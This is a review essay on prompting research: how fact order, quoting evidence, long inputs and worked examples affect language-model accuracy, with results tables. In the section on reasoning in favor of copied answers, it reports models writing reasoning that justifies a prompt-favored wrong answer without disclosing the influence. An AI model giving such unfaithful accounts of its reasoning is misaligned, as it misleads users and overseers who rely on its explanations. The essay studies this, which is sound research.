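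Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, found that most of the 16 open-weight models they tested were almost perfect on chains of up to 128 rules, and that irrelevant rules hurt only some models, mainly when there were many such rules. But they kept the chain in forward order, and the right answer in both tests was always "True", so a model that always answers "True" would get a perfect score.

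None of these papers repeats R-GSM or the 2024 proofs on a reasoning model. Judging by GPT-5.4, order probably now has little effect on strong models that reason before answering, at least on short problems. Such a model can list and sort the facts in its hidden reasoning without a special prompt.

The evidence is less encouraging for smaller models and for other kinds of problems. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) used questions that tend to trigger human fallacies, and reversing the premises significantly reduced these errors in most models tested. When Nhayakkat and colleagues rearranged phrases within sentences, GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, lost about 10 points in both languages with the step-by-step prompt.

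Irrelevant facts also remain a problem for small reasoning models. *DAGGER* (2026) added such facts to math problems in Bangla. These models did better than ordinary ones but still lost 14 to 20 points, and they used about five times as many tokens. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters on simple arithmetic with irrelevant numbers added. The model's attention to those numbers was far higher when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

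## Quoting a long document before answering questions about it

Extracting the facts first should help more with a document of several hundred pages than with a short problem. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) reports an early test of this, in which the model quoted the document before answering.

Anthropic took an issue of a daily US government publication that was too recent to be in Claude's training data and split it into sections. Claude wrote five multiple-choice questions about each section, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. For every question, Anthropic then joined randomly chosen sections into a new document of roughly 75,000 or 90,000 tokens, with the relevant section at the beginning, middle or end.

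Most of the testing used Claude Instant 1.2, a small model with more room for improvement than Claude 2. Given only the relevant section, it answered about 90% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic discarded the others as too hard. Given a section that didn't contain the answer, it got 34% right, somewhat better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Anthropic compared four prompting strategies:

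- The prompt contained only the document and the question.
- The prompt also contained two solved general-knowledge questions, such as who the first US president was.
- The prompt contained two solved questions about other sections of the same document.
- The prompt contained five such questions.

Each strategy had one version in which Claude answered directly and another in which it first copied relevant quotes into a scratchpad, a part of the reply reserved for notes.

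Quoting helped in every head-to-head comparison, at a small cost in time. Solved questions about the same document also helped, and five helped more than two, while the general-knowledge questions made no difference. But when the answer was at the very end of the document, the scratchpad and the examples could lower accuracy. Anthropic suspects the examples, which put more text between the end of the document and the place where Claude has to answer. The copied quotes add to that distance too. (The head-to-head comparisons presumably average over the three positions.)

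Claude 2 took the test only with the bare question and with the strategy that had worked best for Claude Instant. Its accuracy rose from 0.939 to 0.961, a 36% drop in its error rate, from 6.1% to 3.9%. That strategy combined quotes with solved examples, so the gain can't be credited to quoting alone. Claude had also written the answer key, which contained some wrong answers, so a difference of 2 points is harder to interpret.

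The test is evidence that quoting helps, but it doesn't show whether the order matters, because none of the prompts put the quotes after the answer.

### A model that was reluctant to answer

Anthropic saw a much larger gain in December 2023, when it tested Claude 2.1 on questions about one sentence buried in a very long text. The score rose from 27% to 98% when Claude's reply began with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", according to *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (Willison, 2023).

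The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* reports Anthropic's explanation that quoting first made Claude more willing to answer, rather than better at finding the sentence. The company had trained Claude 2.1 to make fewer unfounded statements about long documents, so the model tended not to answer when the document gave too little support for an answer. In one test, the researchers put a sentence declaring November 21 "National Needle Hunting Day" in the middle of a legal text. When a user asked about the holiday, Claude wouldn't recognise it because the sentence was so out of place.

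The low score therefore mostly measured the model's reluctance to answer. A reply that begins by promising a quote is unlikely to continue with a refusal, and once the reply contains the sentence about the holiday, the answer follows easily. The same mechanism led GPT-4 to defend a wrong "No", but here the opening leads the model to the evidence. The Decoder reports that the opening also improved answers about sentences that did fit their surroundings, so reluctance may not explain everything.

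Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic no longer accepts such pre-written openings, so an instruction to quote first has to do the job.

### Line numbers in place of quotes

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested a shorter kind of extraction on newer models. They numbered the lines of the input and asked each model to list the lines its answer was based on and then give the answer. A second prompt asked for the answer alone. In one example, a line hidden in a long text mentions that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is who can't eat brandade. The model has to find the line and know that brandade contains fish.

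On inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, Claude Sonnet and Gemini models were 9 to 19 points more accurate when they listed the lines before answering. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 gained up to 16 points, but GPT-OSS-120B did not improve. In an easier test, where the hidden facts looked nothing like the surrounding text, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were almost always right with either prompt.

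A line number doesn't copy any of the evidence, so these gains can't come from having the relevant text close to the answer. Perhaps having to name a line makes the model locate the evidence before it answers. But the two prompts also differ in other ways. For example, only the prompt that asks for line numbers lets the model reply that the text doesn't contain the answer. The test was also small. For each type of question and each length, the researchers tried 16 placements of the hidden sentence, so a single answer changed the score by 6 points.

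### Quotes before or after the verdict

To find out whether order matters, an experiment has to ask for the same quotes in both positions. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, did this with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 items from each of five data sets:

- MultiRC has questions about short paragraphs.
- SciFact asks whether a scientific abstract supports a claim.
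- WikiAttack asks whether a comment on Wikipedia is a personal attack.
- Evidence Inference asks what effect a treatment had, according to a scientific article.
- HealthFC asks whether a medical review or trial report supports a claim about health.

Every prompt in this table included worked examples. The figures are percentage accuracies.

| Data set | GPT-4: no quotes | GPT-4: quotes first | GPT-4: verdict first | Gemini: no quotes | Gemini: quotes first | Gemini: verdict first |
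|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| SciFact | 84.3 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 82.0 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| WikiAttack | 77.7 | 74.3 | 79.0 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 72.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 76.7 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| HealthFC | 73.3 | 78.3 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 81.9 | 80.9 |

GPT-4 did better on four of the five sets when it gave the verdict first, and the difference was statistically significant on three of them (MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC). Gemini showed no significant difference between the two orders on any set. These results don't show an advantage for quoting first.

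Quoting in either order raised accuracy on Evidence Inference and HealthFC, which have the longest documents. When the model gave its verdict before quoting, the improvement must have come from the prompt, as it did with Ye and Durrett's answer-first examples. Either the request for evidence helped, or the worked examples did by showing the evidence in other documents. Some of the gains in studies that compare quoting with not quoting may therefore have little to do with order.

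For Evidence Inference, the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, and when it had to quote first, 40% of its replies contained no valid quote. The published counts show that the 88.8% accuracy covers only the other 179 articles. If the excluded articles were harder than average, that figure is too high.

### Long inputs do harm even when the model finds everything

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a model that can find all the relevant facts does as well on a long input as on a short one. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts and the question in short problems, including some from GSM8K and MMLU. In a separate run, they had the model recite the facts and the question word for word.

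At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as without the essays. Its accuracy on these problems still fell by 24.2% (apparently percentage points, as in the paper's tables).

The researchers then tried to remove the possible causes. When they replaced the essays with blank spaces, which should distract a model very little, Llama and a Mistral model still lost at least 7% on every task. When they moved the facts next to the question and put the spaces in front of both, the losses reached 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Finally, they masked the filler so that the models couldn't attend to it, which left the distance between the facts and the question as the only difference from the short problem. Llama's accuracy at adding up three numbers from a list still fell from 97% to 47%.

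One printed reply shows what can go wrong. In the problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 + 46. After 25,000 blank spaces, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't solve the problem.

These results show that quoting within a single reply has limits. The quote puts a copy of the evidence near the answer, but the long document is still part of the input, and the models lost accuracy even when the facts were right beside the question. Du and colleagues therefore split the task into two calls. In the first, the model recites the relevant facts. In the second, it receives only this recitation and the question, as if the user had opened a new chat.

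These are the results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K.

| Tokens of essays added | Direct solution | Recitation, then solution in a new prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% | 5.6 |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% | 22.1 |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% | 23.3 |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% | 27.5 |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% | 31.2 |

The method both puts the facts before the solution and removes the long input. The researchers didn't report a condition in which Mistral recited the facts and then solved the problem with the essays still in view, so they can't separate the two effects. In the first row, there were no essays to discard, and recitation still gained 5.6 points. If recitation contributes roughly that much at every length, most of the 31-point gain comes from the shorter input.

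GPT-4o gained much less on RULER, a benchmark of artificial tasks with long inputs, where it was already doing well. Two of its tasks involve answering questions about a set of documents. On the easier one, reciting first made no difference at 128,000 tokens (88.2% either way) and added 1.8 points at 4,000. On the harder one, the largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens.

In the two-call method, the second call can't recover a fact that the recitation leaves out. Du and colleagues found that open models did worse on RULER with the method than without it, because they often failed to retrieve the right text.

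### Marking the evidence without copying it

Copying out evidence takes time and may not be necessary. *SELFELICIT* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) examined which parts of a passage receive attention in six open models as they begin an answer. In the later layers, the sentences containing the evidence received far more attention than the rest of the passage, even when the answer was wrong. In those cases, the models had in some sense located the evidence but failed to use it.

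Their method, SelfElicit, uses this. The model generates one token, and the software averages the attention that each sentence receives in the upper half of the layers. It then puts a marker before and after any sentence that scores at least half as high as the top one. The model is then instructed to read the marked sentences carefully and answer from the passage.

Liu and colleagues compared this with three other methods on four sets of questions about given passages. In the variant with extraction, the model first copied out the evidence, and the software then marked those sentences in the full passage. Unlike Du and colleagues' method, this didn't shorten the input. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the sets. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the reference, and the last two columns are averages over all four sets.

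| Method | HotpotQA | NewsQA | Tokens written | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.9% | 64.3% | 8.9 | 224 ms |
| "Think step by step" | 60.4% | 64.9% | 8.9 | 225 ms |
| Copy the evidence, then answer | 66.3% | 62.8% | 84.8 | 1,667 ms |
| SelfElicit | 68.5% | 66.9% | 8.7 | 264 ms |

The step-by-step instruction brought no consistent gain across the six models. This is weak evidence against reasoning, because the prompt also said "no explanation is needed". Llama evidently followed that part, since it wrote no more than it did without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B wrote about twice as much with the instruction, and its exact-match score rose on all four sets, by 5.5 points on HotpotQA and by 1 to 2 points on the others.

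Copying the evidence raised exact-match scores on HotpotQA for four of the six models but lowered them on NewsQA for five. HotpotQA requires facts from different paragraphs, and a model that answers immediately can easily miss one of them. It isn't clear why copying lowered scores on news articles.

The extra text made Llama-3.1-8B take more than seven times as long per question. The ratio is so high because the direct answers were only nine tokens long. About 75 extra tokens would matter much less in a reply with a page of analysis.

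SelfElicit did better than copying in 40 of 48 comparisons and took only 18% longer than a direct answer on Llama-3.1-8B. So quoting may help mainly by drawing attention to the right sentences, in which case writing them out isn't essential. However, the method needs a model's attention scores, which companies don't provide for their commercial models. The passages were also much shorter than Anthropic's documents, with the HotpotQA examples in the paper ranging from about 200 to 1,000 words.

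### Copying after a stretch of reasoning

In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) give an argument for extracting first. They gave models a long list of keys, each with a random string as its value. In the direct version, the prompt named the key and the model had to copy its value. In the other version, the key was the solution to a math problem, so the model had to reason before it could look up the value.

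The models usually solved the problem but often couldn't copy the value afterwards. To find out why, the researchers took replies with the right solution and cut them off where the model began to look for the entry. They then supplied the key and the exact beginning of the entry, so the model only had to copy the rest. Each cell shows accuracy for lists of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, then for lists of 64,000 to 128,000.

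| Model | Direct lookup | Lookup after reasoning | After reasoning, with the start of the entry supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% / 25.5% | 27.1% / 2.2% | 40.7% / 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% / 33.8% | 33.0% / 11.9% | 37.7% / 16.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9% / 37.0% | 53.4% / 14.9% | 52.5% / 17.9% |

In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that the key was 2880, went through more than 250 keys from memory and then invented a value. When the researchers supplied "2880," and let it continue, it invented the same value.

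Whitecross and Rahimi call this effect "lost in thought". They suspect that the reasoning text, which resembles the list entries, interferes with copying. Qwen3-8B with thinking off wrote on average only about 240 more tokens than in the direct lookup, yet its accuracy on the shorter lists fell from 82.2% to 47.6%.

The reasoning may not have caused the whole drop. In the direct version, the prompt sometimes named the key before the list, so the model could identify the right entry as it read. In the other version, the key wasn't available until the model had read everything. A cleaner test would name the key only after the list and have the model write unrelated reasoning before the lookup.

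If reasoning does make copying less reliable, it is better to copy first. But the model can't do that in this task, because it doesn't know what to copy until it has solved the problem. Ordinary questions can also require some reasoning before it is clear what to copy. One HotpotQA question asks which South Australian city has the suburb that the cricketer Walter Giffen came from. One sentence in the passage gives his birthplace as Norwood, and another places Norwood in Adelaide. The second sentence doesn't look relevant until the reader knows that Giffen was born in Norwood.

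Search software can also miss some of the facts needed to answer a question. Banerjee and colleagues used it to search a collection of news articles for the ten excerpts most similar to each question. The excerpts contained at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all of the necessary facts for only 19%.

Whitecross and Rahimi therefore trained models to alternate between reasoning and copying. When a RecaLLM model needs a fact, it writes a special token that opens a recall span. Inside the span, the software allows only tokens that continue an exact match with the earlier text. If c is all the text so far and r is what the model has copied since the span opened, the permitted next tokens are

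A(c, r) = {v : r followed by v occurs somewhere in c}

together with a token that closes the span. The software gives every other token a probability of zero. After "2880,", for example, the model can only continue with characters that follow "2880," somewhere in the text.

This guarantees that the copy is exact but not that it is relevant. The text in c also includes what the model has written, so it can copy its own earlier mistake. To teach the models when and what to copy, the researchers first trained them on about 1,600 examples of reasoning with recall spans. They then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 problems, rewarding both right answers and copies of the right passages.

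On the lookup task with math problems, the version based on Qwen2.5-7B improved from 23.0% to 97.6% at the shorter lengths and from 7.5% to 86.3% at the longer ones. Training included this task, so results on outside benchmarks are more informative. The same model's average rose from 81.8 to 92.8 on RULER and from 37.4 to 53.5 on HELMET, a more realistic set of tasks with long inputs. The version based on Llama improved by similar amounts on HELMET overall, but its score for summaries fell from 39.2 to 31.0. Exact copies are less useful for summaries, which have to condense a text.

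The researchers also trained a version of the model without the restriction on tokens, so it could misquote. Accuracy at looking up a key after a math problem fell from 92.8% to 72.1%, but accuracy on questions that needed several facts rose from 62.2% to 70.2%. Exact copying matters for random strings, but a loose quote may work better for ordinary questions.

All of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The question also matters for much larger models, because a reasoning model asked to quote first may already have reasoned at length before it writes the quotes.

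### Quotes that are incomplete or go unused

Large recent models, at least, have little trouble quoting a source exactly. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about medical guidelines and required them to follow each claim with a quote from the source. Every quote from Claude Opus 5 passed the check for exact wording, which allowed formatting differences and omissions marked with an ellipsis. Only 69% of quotes from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 passed.

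Incomplete support was a bigger problem. Claude Opus 5 backed 98.0% of its claims with a valid quote, but only 37.1% of its claims had quotes that supported every detail, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. Most of the other quotes supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotes, the figure for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%, so the sections usually contained the evidence, but the model had quoted too little of it. The models wrote their claims before quoting the evidence. Quoting first might lead a model to write narrower claims, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that order.

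Models also leave out whole facts. Banerjee and colleagues ran a version of their test with two relevant lines, the second of which stated background knowledge that the question required. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main line 64.6% of the time and the second only 21.4%, while GPT-5 cited each line more than 95% of the time. Claude's omission of the second line is less serious than it sounds, because that line agreed with common knowledge and the model could do without it.

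Quoting too much can also cause errors. Elbakian and Carton found that GPT-4 made 50 errors on SciFact when it quoted first. In 30 of them, it had quoted most of the right evidence along with other sentences, and it answered correctly once they pointed out the right evidence. In 40 of its 55 errors on HealthFC, by contrast, GPT-4 had missed evidence that would have led it to the right answer.

A model can answer wrongly even when the correct text is in its prompt. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on facts that had changed since their training, such as which club a footballer plays for. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sports when it had to find the relevant page through a search tool, and none when the page was already in the prompt. The smaller Qwen3-8B made 16 errors in 49 with the search tool and still made 8 with the page in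 the prompt.

Walters and colleagues then gave three models a prompt that contained a footballer's current Wikipedia page but also listed the player's old club as a fact, and estimated which club was the likelier answer at each layer. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the current club was ahead at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few, so the new information had reached the network but didn't determine the answer. Since the prompt named the old club, the test doesn't show whether knowledge from training played a part.

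In another test, the models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating the full prompt after each page a model opened corrected 41 of 157 failures. The pages hadn't changed, so some of those failures happened because the question was too far back in the text.

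## Worked examples in the prompt, and the copying of their answers

A model can take the format of its reply from the solved examples in a few-shot prompt, including the order of reasoning and answer. It can also take the set of possible answers, a way of reasoning, or an answer that fits the example but not the new question.

Take a common example about Leah, who had 32 chocolates, and her sister, who had 42. They ate 35. How many are left?

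| Order | Reply in the example | What the model will tend to write first for a new question |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-first | They had 32 + 42 = 74 in total. After eating 35, they had 74 − 35 = 39 left. The answer is 39. | A calculation with the new numbers |
| Answer-first | The answer is 39. They had 32 + 42 = 74 in total, and 74 − 35 = 39. | "The answer is" and a number |

After the answer-first example, the model has to write a number before it has written any calculation, and 39 is the only number that has followed "The answer is" so far. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research on attention heads, the units that carry out attention in each layer. Some heads locate earlier text that resembles the latest token and copy what came after it, so here they would favor 39. A reasoning-first reply also ends with "The answer is", but by then it contains a result for the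 new question, which competes with 39.

This is a plausible reason to expect more copying from answer-first examples, but no direct test of it has turned up. Ye and Durrett tried both orders in their examples and compared accuracy, not how often the models repeated an example's answer. There is therefore only indirect evidence that OpenAI's rule never to start examples with conclusions guards against copying. A direct test would show a model the same examples in both orders and count how often it wrongly gives one of their answers.

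### Examples with nonsensical reasoning

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), Wang, Min and colleagues tested what models learn from worked reasoning by rewriting the examples so that the reasoning made no sense but the final answers stayed correct. In the new version of the chocolate problem, Leah's sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah. The text then adds 35 to get 45 and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

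These are the results for text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems.

| Reasoning in the examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| Valid | 48.5% |
| Invalid | 39.5% |
| Valid, with its numbers and phrases shuffled | 23.1% |
| Unrelated to the example's question | 11.0% |

The model didn't imitate the faulty logic. When it reached a right answer after the invalid examples, its own steps were almost always sound. It could evidently solve such problems already, and the examples mainly showed it that a reply should consist of steps that use the numbers in the question and build on each other.

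The researchers say the invalid examples retained 80% to 90% of the performance, but that figure includes problems the model could solve without any reasoning in the examples. The invalid examples retained about 73% of the improvement over that baseline, so valid reasoning did matter somewhat.

Shuffling lowered the score by 25 points, nearly three times as much as making the reasoning invalid. In a shuffled example, a result can appear before the numbers it depends on. An answer-first example has the same problem in a more extreme form, but this experiment always left the answer at the end.

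*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) also found that format matters more than subject. Multiple-choice worked examples about common sense considerably improved results on multiple-choice algebra questions, but helped much less with arithmetic problems that required a different type of answer. In both cases, the model did better with no examples and just an instruction to think step by step.

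### Copied labels

Copying is easiest to measure when a model has to choose from a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for movie reviews. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 favors the label that is most common among the examples (majority-label bias) and the labels nearest the end of the prompt (recency bias). Given three positive reviews followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half of them were.

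The same thing happened when the answers were names and places instead of labels. Given four completed facts and asked to complete a fifth, GPT-3 repeated one of the four answers 50.2% of the time, when this was right only 24.7% of the time. It overused the first two answers by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14 and the fourth by 16. (These add up to more than the overall excess, presumably because some examples shared an answer.)

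A single example can be worse than none. On a task with 14 topics, one example lowered GPT-3's average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated that example's topic.

Zhao and colleagues found a simple correction. They replaced the review with the text "N/A", which is neither positive nor negative, and recorded the probability of each label. Any preference for one label must then come from the examples or from the model's general habits. They divided the probabilities for real reviews by these values:

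corrected score of a label = p(label | review) / p(label | "N/A")

With one pair of examples, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. If it rates a new review 60% positive and 40% negative, the corrected scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes from positive to negative.

The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points. GPT-3 could often tell positive reviews from negative ones, but the prompt had shifted the probability threshold that separated them. With one prompt, the model would have been right 94% of the time if it had called a review positive only when it gave that label a probability above 68%, instead of the usual 50%.

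### When an example resembles the question

People often choose examples that are similar to the new question, which can make the model more likely to copy their answers. Lyu and colleagues describe a product review that reads "This may be a really cool player, but it's not worth the price." One of the examples in the prompt was "This player is not worth any price." The model answered "terrible" when that example was labeled "terrible", and "great" when the researchers changed the label to "great".

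They call this the copying effect. To measure it, they included the test review among the examples, sometimes with the right label and sometimes with the wrong one. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gave the same label as the example 90.8% of the time when that label was right and 73.9% when it was wrong. For the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%.

The figures for wrong labels are better evidence of copying than those for right labels, since a good model would often choose the right label anyway. With ordinary, correctly labeled examples, GPT-J classified 84.4% of reviews from this set correctly. If the repeated review had no effect, GPT-J should have agreed with a wrong label only about 16% of the time.

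The researchers used the "channel" method, which may exaggerate the effect. Software puts each possible label before the review and picks the label that makes the review's text most probable. If the prompt has already shown the same review with the label "great", the text becomes very probable after "great". A model that writes its own label might copy less.

Lyu and colleagues then tried to build useful examples without knowing any right answers, by taking sentences from a large collection of text and giving them random labels. These are GPT-J's average results on six sets of reviews and tweets, again with the channel method.

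| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| Sentences similar to the question, with random labels | 58.5% |
| The same method, with two changes to prevent copying | 65.8% |
| Real examples with random labels | 67.4% |
| Real examples with correct labels | 67.9% |

The researchers replaced each similar sentence with the one next to it in the source, and labeled the examples with synonyms of the possible answers. The examples said "good" or "bad", while the model had to choose between "great" and "terrible", so a copied label was no longer a valid answer. The two changes turned a small loss into a gain of almost 5 points.

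The last two rows show that correct labels hardly mattered when the examples were chosen at random. GPT-J mostly learned what kind of text to expect and which labels were possible. It relied on an example's label only when the example was similar to the question.

Small recent models still copy the answers in their examples. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) reports that, given one example when classifying images, Qwen2-VL-2B repeated the example's label 83% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 43%. In one case, it called an obvious square a circle because the most recent example was a circle. With more examples, the copying rate fell to about 35–42%.

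*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) found that the label of a single example also affected most models' results on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. An example in which the second sentence did follow usually gave the best results, though Mistral was an exception.

### Removing the neurons that copy

In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) tried to find the parts of a model that cause copying. They define copy bias as giving a wrong answer that matches the answer to one of the examples. They used a task in which the model has to count vowels without being told the rule. For the prompt "New York → 2, Lyon → 1, Florida →", the right answer is 3, and answering 2 or 1 is a copying error.

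The researchers collected prompts that led to such errors and estimated how much each neuron (a single unit of the network) contributed to them. They increased the neuron's weight from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, and at each step calculated how strongly the weight affected the gap in probability between the right answer and the examples' answers. They then set the neurons that contributed most by this estimate to zero, using additional vowel problems to decide which layer to change and how many neurons to remove, up to 10%.

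This also improved results on tasks that had nothing to do with vowels. The table shows accuracy when the prompt contained one example.

| Model | Task | Original model | Copying neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | Opposites of words | 20% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-2 Small | Opposites of words | 6% | 19% | 8% |
| BLOOM-560M | Opposites of words | 57% | 61% | 57% |
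| OPT-350M | Capital letters | 24% | 51% | 23% |
| GPT-2 Small | Capital letters | 24% | 53% | 34% |
| BLOOM-560M | Capital letters | 76% | 81% | 76% |

Removing random neurons rarely helped, so the choice of neurons mattered. The exception was GPT-2 Small on capital letters, where random removal accounted for about a third of the gain.

The definition of copying is loose, because a wrong answer can match an example by chance. This is especially likely with vowel counts, since most words have only a few vowels. Chance matches are much rarer when the answer is the opposite of a word, so the improvement on that task is better evidence that the neurons promote copying.

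These models are tiny by current standards, and they needed the treatment less when given more examples. With four examples, GPT-2 Small was always right on capital letters without it. The researchers also report improvements for Llama 2 and Llama 3 on sentiment and counting tasks.

### The order of the examples

Because of recency bias, just reordering the examples can change the result. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, reordering four movie reviews raised GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

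Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four reviews on models of different sizes and found a similar range. A good order for one model could be bad for another. The same order gave 88.7% accuracy with one version of GPT-2 and 51.6% with a smaller version. Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often.

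The researchers therefore had each model write its own unlabeled test cases, and chose the orders that produced the most even mix of labels. On movie reviews, this raised the largest GPT-2's average accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%. The largest GPT-3 already averaged 93.9% on the same task without this selection, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The effect is much smaller in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, with ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points across orders of the same examples and 2.3 points across different sets of examples. Changing the order therefore affected accuracy almost as much as changing the examples, though both effects were small.

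GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to the order of the examples (2.3 points) than to the choice of examples (2.0). Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, because a reasoning model can give different answers to an identical prompt. The best order for GSM8K was no better than a random one on a set of harder math problems, so anyone optimizing the order has to do it separately for each task.

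### Reasoning in favor of a copied answer

A model that reasons before it answers may notice that an example's answer doesn't fit the new question, or it may construct an argument for that answer. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of the latter from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). When the right answer to every example was option A, the models' reasoning justified A for the new question too, without mentioning the pattern.

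In their own tests, Chua and colleagues found that this pattern had too little effect on GPT-3.5 to be useful, but other patterns affected it strongly. In one test, the examples included the test question itself with a wrong answer, and the prompt told the model to ignore any incorrect labels. In another, a black square marked the right answer in every example and a wrong answer in the new question. The examples contained no reasoning, but GPT-3.5 had to reason step by step before answering.

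| Prompt | Chose the wrong answer that the prompt favored | Accuracy | Reasoning that mentioned the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading pattern | 12.5% | 61.7% | – |
| Same question with a wrong answer | 48.0% | 35.3% | 0 of 46 |
| Black squares | 64.2% | 28.2% | 0 of 55 |

The last column covers replies that gave the favored wrong answer. The researchers checked these replies by hand. One question asked what would be most likely to produce stronger economic growth. The right answer was investment tax credits, but an example had given "a falling stock of capital goods". GPT-3.5 wrote that a falling stock can mean that businesses are investing in newer and more efficient technology, and chose that answer. Someone who read only the reply could not have known where the idea came from.

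Further training reduced this copying. The researchers took prompts in which a user suggests an answer, paired them with the reasoning GPT-3.5 had written without the suggestion, and trained the model on these pairs. The model then repeated the wrong answer from the examples 22.8% of the time, down from 48.0%. Training on its own replies without any misleading prompts lowered the rate only to 40.0%.

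Reasoning before the answer doesn't reliably prevent a model from copying from examples that show only answers. When examples include full reasoning, the model can copy the steps too.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters by putting long, high-quality solutions to similar problems in the prompt. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from a math competition, accuracy fell by about 6 to 16 points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On difficult science questions, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three. Some of the drop may be due to the prompt's length, since Du and colleagues found that long inputs lower accuracy even when they contain nothing misleading.

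The researchers attribute part of the loss to copying, but one of their two illustrations is weaker than it looks. It involves a problem about an eight-digit number that uses the digits 1 to 8 and is divisible by 22. The worked example in the prompt split the same digits into two groups with sums of about 18, and the model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18.

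Wang, Liang and colleagues call this a misapplied shortcut, but the conclusion is correct if each digit appears once. The digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even, and it must also be a multiple of 11. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. The difference must therefore be zero, which makes both sums 18. The model may still have copied the claim instead of deriving it.

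The other illustration shows a real error. In a problem about a row of chairs, no occupied chair could have both of its neighbors occupied. Two people could therefore sit side by side, but three could not. In the example, even two people could not sit side by side, and the model wrongly applied that restriction to this problem too.

In one test, the model reasoned with one example in the prompt. The software then deleted the example, and the model answered from the question and its reasoning alone. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt. It was still lower than with no example, presumably because the example had already affected the reasoning.

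A longer procedure, with several rounds of work, did better than using no example. The model compared the example problem with the new one, extracted a general strategy from the example, and then solved the new problem without seeing the example's solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34% to 48%, a gain of about four problems out of 30.

### Do strong models still need examples?

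Wei and colleagues used examples in 2022 because their models didn't reason well without them. By 2025, many models reasoned by default. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and other families on GSM8K and MATH, a larger set of competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. Some also included up to eight worked examples.

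Examples initially raised scores on GSM8K, mainly because they led models to write answers in a format that the scoring software could read. The software took the last number in each reply as the answer, and without examples, replies often didn't end with the answer. When the researchers changed the software to read the boxed answer instead, the advantage disappeared, and most strong models did as well or better without examples.

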